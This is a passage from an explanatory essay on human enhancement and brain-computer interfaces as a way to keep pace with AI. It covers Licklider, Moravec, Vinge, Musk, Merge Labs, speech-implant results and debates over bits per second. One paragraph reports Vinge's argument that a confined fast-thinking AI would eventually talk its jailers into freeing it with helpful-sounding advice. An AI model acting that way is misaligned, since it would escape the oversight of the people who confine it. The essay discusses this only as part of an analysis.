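# Human enhancement and merging with machines as a way to keep pace with artificial intelligence

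## What it would mean to keep pace with AI by enhancing humans

Human enhancement means raising a person's abilities above what is normal for humans. Medicine usually aims to restore a lost ability, as when a cochlear implant lets a deaf woman follow speech again. A device that let her hear bats would be enhancement. People have wanted enhancement for longer life, for war and for space travel, and since about the 1980s some have also wanted it because artificial intelligence (AI) may come to think better than people do. They hope that people who add machinery to their own minds will not fall behind.

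Humans could fall very far behind AI if it reaches superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds in nearly every field. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes the classic argument for expecting superintelligence, which the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual activities would design better machines than humans can, and human intelligence would soon be left far behind. He thought such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Much of today's work on meeting that condition is called alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend or value, whereas enhancement tries to improve people's own abilities.

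The most ambitious kind of enhancement is hybridisation, or merging, which means joining artificial components to a human mind so closely that the person, now a hybrid, does some of her thinking with them. Most advocates envision doing this with a brain-computer interface (BCI), which reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or does both. Journalists often define BCIs more narrowly. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026), for instance, describes a BCI as a system for controlling computers with thoughts. That covers only half of what merging would need, because it leaves out writing to the brain. Without that, a person can send commands by thought but still receives the machine's results through her eyes and ears.

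### Degrees of closeness

Several cases lie between an ordinary computer user and a mind that runs entirely on a computer, and advocates and critics often have different ones in mind.

1. A tool in the hand. Vinge's example was a person with a PhD and a good workstation, a team that he thought could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test of 1993.
2. An AI assistant in constant use. A programmer might hand most of the day's coding to an AI system and talk the rest over with it.
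3. An implant that reads. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* describes the best-known case, the chips of Elon Musk's company Neuralink. Electrodes in the motor cortex, the region that controls movement, pick up a paralysed person's attempts to move a hand, and software turns them into movements of a cursor.
4. An implant that also writes. The responsive neurostimulator, which American surgeons have given to people with epilepsy for more than a decade, records brain activity, detects patterns that tend to come before a seizure and delivers a pulse of current.
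5. Replaced tissue. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, imagines a robot surgeon that maps a clump of about 100 neurons and runs a program that models the clump. The patient, who is awake, presses a button to switch between the clump and the program. If she notices no difference, the surgeon removes the clump and starts on the next. Halfway through, she would be thinking partly with tissue and partly with software.
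6. Whole brain emulation, or uploading: running a detailed computer model of a particular person's brain so that it thinks as that person does. Moravec's patient gets there when the last clump is gone. He adds that a scanner might do the whole job at once.

Tools, assistants and both kinds of implant exist. Nobody has carried out Moravec's surgery or emulated a human brain.

A closer connection between a person and a machine does not necessarily give the person more power. A paralysed man with an implant that reads his brain signals gets roughly the control that other people get from a mouse, while a lawyer using an AI assistant on her laptop may get far more help with her thinking. Closeness might matter a great deal later if implants come to carry much more information than they do now, but the case for that has to rest on something other than closeness itself.

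There is also a dispute about where on the scale merging begins. Sam Altman's essay *The Merge* (2017) argued that it had begun some years earlier, since phones direct what people do, social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines determine what they think. Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, replied that he was fairly convinced it had not. If merging requires components that take part in a person's thinking, Hudson has the stronger argument, because a feed that worsens someone's mood acts on her mind from outside, as bad weather does. An assistant that drafts her arguments all day is harder to classify, and philosophers disagree about what would make it a part of her.

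### Competing, overseeing and sharing

"Keeping pace" is an equally loose phrase, and it covers at least three different wishes.

Keeping pace can mean being able to compete for work and power in a world with very capable AI systems. Altman's essay is mostly about power. He wrote that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, and that he would prefer a single team. On the economic side, Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that entrepreneurs and investors expect AI to become so advanced that people will be willing, and perhaps compelled, to augment their brains to take advantage of it.

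Another goal is to oversee AI systems, which means understanding their actions well enough to judge and, where necessary, stop them. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* describes a similar goal when it suggests that humans will need an accelerated fusion with machines to keep their "collective grasp on the world".

The remaining wish is to take part in what AI achieves rather than just watch. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, looked forward to a greatly lengthened life but was dismayed at the thought of spending it "staring stupidly" at machines while they explained their discoveries in baby-talk. He wanted people to participate fully. Someone can want this without fearing the machines or needing a job.

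A proposal can satisfy one of these wishes and do nothing for another. Suppose an implant lets a mathematician absorb an AI system's proof directly, so that she understands in a minute what would have taken a month of reading. She can then share fully in the discovery. The implant hardly helps her compete, because the system finished the proof before she began, and an institute that wants theorems has no more reason to employ her than before. Its value for oversight is uncertain. She can now judge proofs that used to be beyond her, but if the system produces a thousand a day, she will see very few of them. Her feeling of having understood a proof also comes through the implant, so it may not be an independent check.

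Vinge distinguished a mind that is merely faster than a human one, which he called weakly superhuman, from one that is better in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would produce any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. By the same reasoning, an emulated accountant who ran a thousand times faster than his colleagues might stay competitive in accounting but still be unable to understand an intelligence that was better in kind, let alone supervise it.

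### From the cyborg to Merge Labs

Clynes and Kline (1960), in *Cyborgs and Space*, proposed the word "cyborg" for an astronaut whose body had artificial parts that regulated it without conscious attention. Their working example was a small pump, already tried in rats, that released a drug under the skin at a slow and steady rate. If the pump were connected to a blood pressure sensor, the difference between each reading and a target value could control the dose, giving the body one more automatic control of the kind it was born with. The purpose was to relieve the astronaut of the chores of staying alive so that he could explore and think, and Clynes and Kline took it for granted that his thinking was already good enough.

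In 1957 Licklider, an American psychologist who later directed government money into early computer research, kept a log of his working hours. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's figures into comparable form. In one case the conversion took hours and the conclusion a few seconds. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a partnership like that between the fig tree, which needs an insect to pollinate it, and the insect, which needs the tree for food. Humans would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between, quickly enough to keep up with a train of thought.

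Licklider expected this partnership to be temporary. He conceded that machines alone might do most of the thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had guessed that it would be 1980 before machines could do much militarily significant thinking by themselves. Licklider calculated that this left five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. People who cite him as a forefather of merging tend to leave this out. He saw symbiosis as a way to make the most of the time before machines could think on their own, and he offered no plan for what came after.

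Two years later, Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who went on to invent the computer mouse, took a broader view in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He argued that a person's effectiveness comes from a whole system made up of the trained human and his artifacts, language and methods. He doubted that native intelligence held anyone back. Improving any component could allow the others to improve in turn, and he saw no reason why the gains should not compare with those in travel since the days of the horse and the sailing ship. He gave the example of an architect who designs a hillside building on a screen while a computer "clerk" redraws the view, supplies catalogue data and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road on midsummer mornings. Engelbart recommended starting with tools for programmers, so that the first gains would speed up the next ones. He also observed that a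 person affects the world only through "limited motor channels", and later advocates of implants built a whole case on this point.

In these early texts, the human mind is in charge and needs better support. By the late 1980s Moravec, at Carnegie Mellon University, had come to see the mind as the part that would fail. He considered genetic engineering inadequate, since improved people would still have brains made of neurons, which switch less than a thousand times per second. He therefore proposed the surgery on clumps of neurons and a range of alternatives. In one of these, surgeons cut the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain and connect both ends to a computer. At first the computer only relays signals between the halves. Over the years it learns to imitate both halves and begins to insert its own messages, and as the brain ages it takes over the functions the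 brain loses. Moravec considered all this realistic and desirable, arguing that machines would otherwise overtake people and shut them out of everything interesting.

Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, put the idea in its best-known context. He predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would appear between 2005 and 2030 and called this event the Singularity, a point beyond which existing models of the future stop working. He listed four routes to it: an intelligent computer, a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, an interface so intimate that its users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He called work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, and thought it was probably a much easier route than pure AI because the hardest design problems are already solved in humans. He had hoped that amplification would be clearly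 safer, but after going through the proposals he could say only that it might give people more options. A reviewer had warned him that amplified individuals would form a sinister elite, and Vinge himself suspected that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one with a core of evolved aggression.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized these ideas. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he forecast that the non-biological part of human intelligence would eventually predominate. In 2002, surgeons implanted an array of 100 electrodes in a nerve in the left arm of Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at Reading, who used the signals to control a robotic hand. Elon Musk said at a conference in 2016 that people risked becoming something like house cats beside superintelligent machines, and he recommended adding a digital layer to the brain. He co-founded Neuralink that year. His main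 argument is that bandwidth, the amount of information that passes between a brain and the outside world each second, is far too low.

Altman, who had co-founded OpenAI with Musk and others, published his essay the following year. He wrote that merging could mean plugging electrodes into the brain or simply becoming close friends with a chatbot. If humans did not work out what a successful merge looks like, he warned, they would serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then has no further use. Hudson objected that this plan assumes the machines will want to bring people along, and that Altman gave no reason why they should. Altman's tone has since cooled. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes him in 2025 as writing that the merge "happens slowly", and The Nation (2026) contrasts the essay with a May 2026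 post in which he said that OpenAI wanted to build tools that elevate people, not entities that replace them.

By then Altman had also helped to found a company with the old name, Merge Labs. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced on 15 January that OpenAI was joining the first funding round of the research laboratory, whose stated long-term mission is "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". Its co-founders are the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, the entrepreneurs Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, and Altman "in a personal capacity". OpenAI did not disclose how much it invested. Bloomberg and Core Memory put the whole round at $252 million, and Core Memory listed Bain Capital and the entrepreneur Gabe Newell among the other investors.

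Merge Labs wants to reach many more neurons than present implants do, without pushing electrodes into the brain. According to Core Memory, the founders plan to start with ultrasound, which penetrates many centimetres of tissue, and to add proteins that would attach to neurons and make their activity easier for ultrasound to detect. Ultrasound may also be able to alter brain activity, which would let a device send signals to the brain as well as read them. Most of this does not yet exist in a form usable in a mainstream medical device, and no current gene therapy could spread such proteins widely enough through a brain. Blania expects the work to take many years. The first trials will be on patients, but Norman holds that restoration and augmentation "live on a continuum", so a device that restores a lost function can later supply a new one.

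OpenAI's announcement presents BCIs as a more natural way for anyone to interact with AI, and doesn't mention rival species or bootloaders. Blania, too, speaks mostly of sharing. He says very capable AI is coming, and he wants a device that helps people imagine and understand more, so that the technology means something to them. A laboratory could achieve all of that without changing the balance of power between humans and machines.

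### The general argument

Despite their differences, those who look to enhancement as protection against being left behind rely on roughly the same reasoning.

1. AI systems will surpass unaided humans in nearly every field.
2. Those who fall far behind in ability lose their influence over what happens.
3. Artificial components can raise human ability fast enough and far enough to prevent this.
4. The beings with raised abilities are still us.

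These premises imply that humans can keep their influence by adding artificial components to their minds. To show that humans should do so, an advocate must also show that enhancement is better than the other options, such as slowing AI down or putting the same effort into alignment. Anyone who cares mainly about sharing can replace "lose their influence" with "miss the best of what minds achieve" and adjust the conclusion to match.

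People dispute every one of the premises. Vinge himself thought the first might be false, because single neurons could be doing far more computing than most researchers believed. AI's progress since 1993 has made that doubt harder to sustain, though people still disagree widely about how far and how quickly AI will advance.

Rulers have often kept their authority over advisers cleverer than themselves, so the second premise is less certain than it looks. Humans might likewise stay in charge of aligned AI systems. Vinge considered two ways of keeping humans in charge, confinement and built-in rules, and rejected both. He thought confinement would fail because an AI that thinks a million times faster than its jailers would eventually find helpful-sounding advice that sets it free. He also thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals,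 and that competition would favour the rivals. His objection to rules assumes that safety always reduces ability, which many alignment researchers would contest.

The third premise contains two separate claims, "fast enough" and "far enough". Merge Labs might succeed completely, but only after the AI systems it is supposed to match have arrived. Even if implants arrive in time, they might raise ability only a little, because the slow biological part limits the speed of the combined system. OpenAI expects AI to speed up BCI research, which may help with the timing, but AI can also help people build better AI.

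Moravec and Vinge, two of the people most drawn to the idea of merging with machines, gave the best reasons to doubt the fourth premise. Moravec expected transferred minds to exchange memories and skills so freely that the concept of "you" would become fuzzy, and larger, communal selves would replace individual ones. Vinge wondered what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown vast enough could have with the one it started as. These doubts put the fourth premise in tension with the third. A modest implant leaves its owner recognisably herself but probably far behind the machines, and the changes that might let her catch up are the ones that make it hardest to say whether she is still the same person.

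## Bandwidth between brain and machine

Elon Musk's case for brain implants is the best-known attempt to show that artificial components could raise human ability enough to keep up with AI, and it is based on the speed of communication between people and machines. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes him as saying that "we have a bandwidth problem", that communication through the fingers is "just too slow", and that Neuralink's long-term purpose is an interface fast enough for people to be "symbiotic with AI". His argument depends on four premises.

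1. People put out information very slowly, because it has to pass through their fingers or mouths.
2. This slowness is the main thing that separates people from computers. The mind behind the fingers could send far more if it had a better outlet.
3. An implant can provide that outlet.
4. With a wide enough channel, human will would stay coupled to AI, so that the machines went on doing what people want.

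Musk leaves the fourth premise mostly implicit. Without it, a faster interface would be convenient but would not keep anyone from being left behind.

Musk's latest forecast concerns the third premise. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* reports that on 30 October 2026 he posted that output from Neuralink's first product, Telepathy, would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". A Russian news report, *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026), adds that he has repeatedly predicted "conceptual telepathy", in which people exchange thoughts without words. Several implants already turn attempted speech into text, so the forecast about speed can be compared with how fast they are and what limits them. The forecast about wordless exchange can't yet be assessed this way because no working device exists.

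### How attempted speech becomes text

To say "bat", a person closes her lips, drops her jaw and lifts the tip of her tongue, and neurons in the motor cortex direct each movement. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023) found that the neural activity for these movements can persist for years after the muscles stop responding properly. Their participant at Stanford was a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. She could no longer speak intelligibly, but her cortex still produced a distinct pattern of activity for each sound.

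A team at the University of California, Davis, built a system that uses such instructions to produce text. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works for a man with ALS.

1. Surgeons placed four small grids in the speech area of his motor cortex. Each grid has 64 electrodes 1.5 millimetres long.
2. When he tries to speak, the equipment measures the voltage at every electrode 30,000 times a second. Software boils this down to two numbers per electrode every 20 milliseconds: roughly, how often nearby neurons fired and how strong the signal was.
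3. A neural network turns those numbers into phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another. Every 80 milliseconds it gives a probability for each of the 39 phonemes of American English and for silence.
4. Language models combine these probabilities with the statistics of English to find the most likely sentence. If the network cannot separate "bat" from "pat", the neighbouring words usually settle it.
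5. The text appears on a screen, and a synthetic copy of the man's former voice can read it out.

The network first needs examples to learn from. Researchers ask the participant to try to say sentences shown on a screen, so they know which sounds should go with which signals. The Stanford team had collected 10,850 such sentences by its final day of testing.

Much of the system's accuracy comes from the language model. In the Stanford tests, the neural network got about one phoneme in five wrong. With a 50-word vocabulary, the language model corrected most of these errors, leaving 9.1 per cent of words wrong. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, enough for general English, 23.8 per cent were wrong. Willett and colleagues later cut that figure to 17.4 per cent by running the same recordings through a better language model.

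### What the implants have achieved

The Stanford participant averaged 62 words a minute, more than three times the previous record for any BCI, set by another participant using a device that decoded handwriting movements. She used her voice on five days of testing and mouthed the words silently on three, which tired her less. The study showed that a large vocabulary was possible, although nearly a quarter of the words were wrong, too many for easy conversation.

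The Davis team reduced the errors. Its 2024 trial paper, *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, covered the same man with ALS. A review of the field, *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, gives his result as 97.5 per cent word accuracy with a 125,000-word vocabulary over more than eight months. He later used the system in daily life. Card and colleagues report that he used it for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, mostly with no researcher present, and kept a full-time job. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. Before the implant he had managed 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse, and 6.8 when people who knew him well interpreted his speech.

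When he repeated sentences from a screen, the best version of the decoder got 99.2 per cent of the words right. In his own conversations, he marked 53.3 per cent of sentences as exactly right, corrected another 12.9 per cent himself and rated 26.1 per cent as mostly correct. He judged strictly, counting "cats" for "cat" as a mistake, and he often ran several sentences together, which gave each combined sentence more chances to contain an error. Still, the conversation figures are a better guide to everyday use. These results come from only one person, who also needed carers to spend about 20 minutes a day connecting him by wires through the skin to a trolley of computers.

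In the first study of Neuralink's wireless implant, PRIME, paralysed people mainly used it to move a cursor, while the company's VOICE trial aims to restore speech. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) describes how the second VOICE participant, Kenneth Shock, who has ALS, trained the decoder by speaking sentences aloud, then mouthing them, then saying them in his mind without moving. By March 2026 Neuralink had an eighteenth patient, a paralysed British army veteran, and was extending its trials abroad. The American regulator, the FDA, gave the speech device "breakthrough" status in May 2025, which can speed up a review but is far from approval. РБК-Україна's *Управління iPhone силою думки* notes that the implants remain research devices that no regulator has approved.

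In a post of 28 October 2026, Neuralink reported its best speech result, in which one VOICE participant reached 75 words a minute with 5.8 per cent of words wrong and a 125,000-word vocabulary. According to another Russian report, *«Телепатия»*, he did so in his first week, and the company described the pace as comparable with normal conversation. Willett and colleagues put natural conversation at 160 words a minute, more than twice as fast. No independent scientists have reviewed the result, and a company that reports its best participant's best week will give a higher number than an average over two years. The review of the field describes a woman with severe paralysis whose implant reached a higher median speed, 78 words a minute, though a quarter of the words were wrong. If Neuralink's figure is accurate, the advance is reaching that speed with few errors on a wireless device.

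These results strongly support implants as a treatment. One man went from six words a minute to 56, which is a large gain. The results are much weaker evidence for enhancement, because every participant started with impaired speech or movement and none has yet matched the speed of a healthy speaker.

Willett and colleagues found that doubling the number of electrodes cut the share of wrong words by about 43 per cent. If this held for three more doublings, an error rate of 23.8 per cent would fall to about 4.4. A lower error rate would also let people speak faster, because they can trade accuracy for speed. In benchmark tests the Davis participant got more than 99 per cent of words right at about 31 words a minute when he tried to use his voice, and 96.5 per cent at about 50 when he mouthed silently. Extra electrodes can bring an implant up to the speed of speech, but even a perfect decoder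 of attempted speech would produce words only as fast as the user attempted them. To go faster, the device would have to read something other than an attempt to speak.

### Counting in bits

Both sides of the argument use bits per second, because words per minute is an awkward unit for comparing people with machines. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers are enough to pick one item out of about a million.

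English text carries much less information than the number of keys on a keyboard suggests, because it is so predictable. After "q" almost everyone can guess "u", and after half a sentence a reader can often guess the next word. Zheng and Meister use an estimate of about 1 bit per character. If a word takes about six characters, counting the space, one word a minute is about 0.1 bits per second. Neuralink's 75 words a minute is then about 7.5 bits per second, speech at 150 words a minute is about 15, and the Davis participant's daily use is about 5.6. Mistakes would lower the true figures for implants slightly.

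Other ways of counting give quite different estimates for the same activity. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) estimated about 39 bits per second for speech, averaged over 17 languages. It multiplied the number of syllables spoken per second by the information in each syllable, measured by how surprising the syllable is given only the one before it. Someone who has heard the whole sentence so far can predict the next syllable much better, so it carries fewer bits. The estimate of 1 bit per character assumes that the listener uses this longer context.

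The information rate can also be calculated without considering context, which gives a higher figure for the same words. If all 125,000 words in an implant's vocabulary were equally likely, each would carry about 17 bits, and 75 words a minute would come to about 21 bits per second. Rates for implants and speech should therefore be compared using the same method. With any method applied to both, Neuralink's 75 words a minute is half the information rate of speech at 150 words a minute.

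The choice of unit also matters for Musk's forecast, which could prove right in words per minute but wrong in bits. Suppose an implant user begins a sentence and AI software completes it. Her output in words might soon pass the fastest speaker's, but the words that the software could predict carry little information from her. Only bits are relevant to Musk's argument, which is about how much people can convey of what they want.

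Engineers also often use "bandwidth" to mean the amount of neural data an implant records. Each second, the Davis system takes more than 7 million voltage readings to produce its user's 5.6 bits of output. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) distinguishes between the signals a device can record, the brain states software can tell apart, and what a person can select, confirm and express. Recording a thousand times as many signals could barely increase what the person can express.

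### Whether the fingers are the bottleneck

Musk's second premise is that slow fingers limit the output of a fast mind. If so, people should be much quicker at tasks, or parts of tasks, that involve no movement. Zheng and Meister collected measurements from laboratories, competitions and paid work to test this.

One of the best examples in "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" is a sport in which players study a Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and then solve it from memory. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so taking in one arrangement means absorbing about 65 bits. In a record run of 12.78 seconds, the player looked at the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, and solved it in the remaining seven or so. If his hands had been the bottleneck, he would have taken in the cube in a small fraction of the time he needed to turn it. Memory champions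 absorb about 18 bits per second when they study a shuffled pack of cards, and about 5 when they memorise strings of ones and zeros. Expert typists and professional players of the video game StarCraft both reach about 10.

From such figures Zheng and Meister conclude that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second and that perception and action are evenly matched. They call the belief that the two are mismatched "the Musk illusion". At any moment a person could do or think any of about a thousand things, so she feels as if she has them all in mind at once, though she can only take them one at a time. They suggest that Musk use a telephone instead of electrodes, because they predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes he had.

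The round figure is less precise than it sounds. Zheng and Meister's table puts reading at 28 to 45 bits per second and object recognition at 30 to 50, but it mixes several ways of counting, so differences of this size don't mean much. On the generous assumption that the inner limit is 50 bits per second and speech carries 15, an ideal implant would let a person express herself a little over three times as fast as she does now. That would be well worth having, and would arguably satisfy Musk's forecast. But compared with a home internet connection of 100 million bits per second, 50 is hardly different from 15, and the gap that worries Musk would remain.

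Critics have found two more serious gaps in the evidence. In The New York Times (2024), Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, pointed out that the count omits the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". That reflects the complexity of the nervous system but does little to support Musk's case for implants, since people don't want an implant to tell an AI system how they are keeping their balance. For conscious tasks and memories, Sauerbrei found the argument for a low rate "pretty airtight".

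The other gap, which is harder to close, is that every task in the survey has a correct answer and ends in a visible response. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that they had to leave out activities such as dancing and dreaming, for which nobody knows how to define the rate. If people had a rich stream of plans and meanings that never reached behaviour, these tests would not measure it. Jiang is mostly sceptical of Musk's vision but accepts that the size of any such hidden stream is an open empirical question. The strongest argument left for a defender of the second premise is that measurements of behaviour cannot prove that a better output channel would be useless.

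Jiang nevertheless gives a reason to expect that the brain does not produce output much faster than the body can express it. Mammalian brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet their main rhythms run at similar frequencies. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that muscles may explain this, because the proteins that contract them hardly vary between mammals, and commands from the brain have to arrive when the muscles can use them. On this view, there was no evolutionary advantage in planning thousands of times faster than the body could act. The hypothesis is speculative, and humans use their brains for many things, such as algebra, that they did not evolve to do. Still, it makes it less natural to assume that a slow body is holding back a much faster mind.

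Some implant makers have accepted the low figure. Matt Angle of Paradromics, a company with an obvious interest in high data rates, grants in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that people operate at something like 10 to 50 bits per second, and that this undermines stories in which a BCI frees the mind from its body. He defends better implants on other grounds. A device may have to record an enormous amount of neural activity to recover a simple intention, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. He also says that people want to see the Grand Canyon, and that a description would be a poor substitute. Both points are good reasons to build high-bandwidth implants, but they don't show that an implant would let a healthy person tell a computer what she thinks any faster.

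### What the eyes already deliver

Keeping pace with AI would also require people to take in information, especially if they hope to oversee AI systems or share in their discoveries. In chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people are limited by how quickly they can extract meaning from data, which a direct connection to the brain would not speed up. He noted that the human retina already sends nearly 10 million bits per second to the brain, which has a large area of cortex specialised in interpreting them.

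Zheng and Meister's more recent estimates strengthen Bostrom's case. They calculate that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can take in about 1.6 billion bits per second and that the optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million. The second figure is ten times his, but the difference hardly matters when a person uses a few tens of bits per second at most. A mathematician can look at every page of an AI system's 300-page proof within minutes but may still need months to understand it.

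A defender of implants can reply that the eye is the wrong comparison, because the brain has to interpret text and pictures, whereas an implant might deliver their meaning directly. Angle thinks there may be representations between the senses and the brain's decisions that a device could stimulate to produce rich experiences with relatively little data. That seems possible, but a person could have a rich experience of a proof without being able to tell whether it is valid.

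Bostrom doubted that anyone could transmit meaning directly. Brains have no shared file formats as computers do. Each brain develops its own way of representing a concept from its own history, so the activity that represents "justice" in one brain might mean nothing in another. Jiang makes a similar argument about skills. A pattern copied from a pianist's cortex would have to fit the recipient's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes, which usually takes years of practice. Better stimulation might shorten the practice. Jiang deliberately leaves open whether a device could write facts and abstract concepts, which someone trying to follow AI research would need most. Unless an implant changed memory itself, though, that person would still have to understand the new material in the ordinary way.

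### Thoughts without words, and before movement

Supporters have a better reply on the output side. Everyone has at times known what they meant but struggled to say it. Perhaps the delay comes from putting thoughts into words, and an implant that read the concepts themselves, as Musk's conceptual telepathy would, could skip that step.

The reply is partly right. Putting an idea into words takes effort, and words may describe a shape or a piece of music poorly. But skipping the words does not by itself convey more information. Picking out one concept from a million takes about 20 bits whether a person names it or a machine finds it in her cortex, so the gain depends on her forming definite concepts faster than she can name them. Jiang also points out that a short sentence can convey a great deal because the listener already shares the speaker's language, surroundings and history. Old friends,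 for example, can arrange to meet by saying "the usual place, at eight."

Concept decoders would also be hard to train. The Stanford and Davis speech decoders could learn from examples because the researchers knew which sentence the participant was attempting. Differences between brains were no obstacle, since each network learned from one person's own attempts. With a wordless thought, it is hard to see what would serve as the correct answer. The researchers could ask the participant to describe the thought, but then the machine would be learning to match words again. Pictures or actions might serve for some thoughts, and researchers have reconstructed the gist of language that people heard or imagined. But nobody has an obvious way to check the answer for an original abstract idea, the kind that a person might most want to send to an AI system.

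A more modest hope is to decode words before they turn into movement. Attempting to speak is slow and tiring for someone with ALS, and the Davis participant's speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words a minute after he switched from trying to use his voice to mouthing words silently. Decoding inner speech, the voice in the head, might remove that effort entirely. It could also help some people who have lost language after a stroke. *Learning to operate an imagined speech Brain-Computer Interface* explains that decoding attempted speech is unlikely to work when the damage is in the areas that produce speech.

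The best evidence for this comes from *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, a 2025 study of four people with electrodes in their motor cortex. Inner speech produced clear activity there, and the researchers decoded sentences that participants imagined saying, in real time. The activity closely resembled that of attempted speech, apart from a component that the researchers interpret as the intention to move. They could also detect parts of some inner speech that participants produced without being asked to, while counting or recalling a sequence. To protect privacy, the researchers developed methods for keeping a decoder from reading inner speech by accident.

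So a device need not wait for the mouth to move, and supporters are right to count this as progress. The study gives much less support to the idea of a faster channel. Inner speech still comes one word at a time, and the researchers found it in the same part of the brain that directs the lips and tongue. When Willett and colleagues recorded from a part of Broca's area that earlier work had linked to higher-level aspects of speech, they found almost no information about the words their participant was attempting. They had only two small electrode grids there, in one person, and other areas may carry more information. For now, though, the speech implants that perform best read instructions for speaking. Neuralink's device works only when the user makes a deliberate mental effort, such as trying to say words or move a cursor. It does not read spontaneous thoughts or memories, according to the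 Russian report on Shock's demonstration.

If a future implant could read spontaneous thoughts, its user would probably not want to send most of them. People consider words they then reject, start plans they drop and feel irritation they would never voice. Jiang argues that a brain signal becomes a person's expression only when that person selects and stands by it. The more possible messages a decoder finds, the more the user has to check. Software could save time by correctly guessing which ones the user would approve, but at some point the user would no longer be deciding what to say. That may not matter much for ordinary messages, but it matters a great deal for commands to a powerful AI system, because the channel is meant to convey what the user wants.

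### How much bandwidth human will needs

The argument's fourth premise is that a wider channel would keep human will coupled to AI. But a person who already knows what she wants needs few bits to tell a machine. Telling it whether to stop takes one bit, and choosing among a million plans takes about 20, or two seconds at Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits per second. The slow part is working out which plan is best, and an implant that only sends her answer faster doesn't speed that up.

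Musk could say that this makes human wishes sound too simple. People's wishes are full of exceptions and matters of degree, and a written instruction may leave most of these out. An AI system that could continuously observe a person's reactions, including doubts she had not yet put into words, might learn her wishes better than one that only read her messages. This is probably the most promising form of his argument, and it doesn't depend on a hidden high-speed mind. However, the implant would then be supplying evidence about her preferences for the AI system to interpret, and she would steer the system only as a customer steers a shop that studies her purchases.

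Zheng and Meister also cannot explain why people are so slow, which gives supporters of enhancement some encouragement. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about as many bits per second as a person expresses through all their behaviour, and the human prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, contains enough neurons for 5,000 flies. They see no shortage of neurons that would limit people to one train of thought at a time. Their best guess is that thinking evolved from the control of movement, where an animal can go only one way at once. If that is right, the speed limit may be an accident of evolution, and it might be possible to lift it. But that would require changing how the brain thinks, which a higher-bandwidth connection to the outside would not do.

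## Other ways to enhance a mind, and how long each would take

Several lines of research aim to change how the brain thinks. Surgeons have stimulated the memory circuits of small groups of patients, companies sell genetic tests that rank embryos by predicted IQ, and biologists grow brain tissue from stem cells. A few hundred people are working towards emulations of whole brains. Enhancement can keep pace with AI only if at least one route raises ability far enough and fast enough. Genetic selection would change the argument slightly because it adds no artificial components, but it aims at the same result.

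Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, surveyed most of these routes in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) and gave a general reason to expect difficulty, which he calls Algernon's law. If a small genetic change made people more intelligent with no drawback, it would probably have spread through the population long ago. So any change that raises intelligence is likely either to have a drawback or to be one that evolution could not reach. Some drawbacks may matter less now than they once did. A brain that burned more energy might have starved its owner in a famine, but an office worker today could eat a little more. Evolution also could not use technology such as electrodes, and it favours people who leave many descendants, whatever their intellectual ability.

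### Memory prostheses

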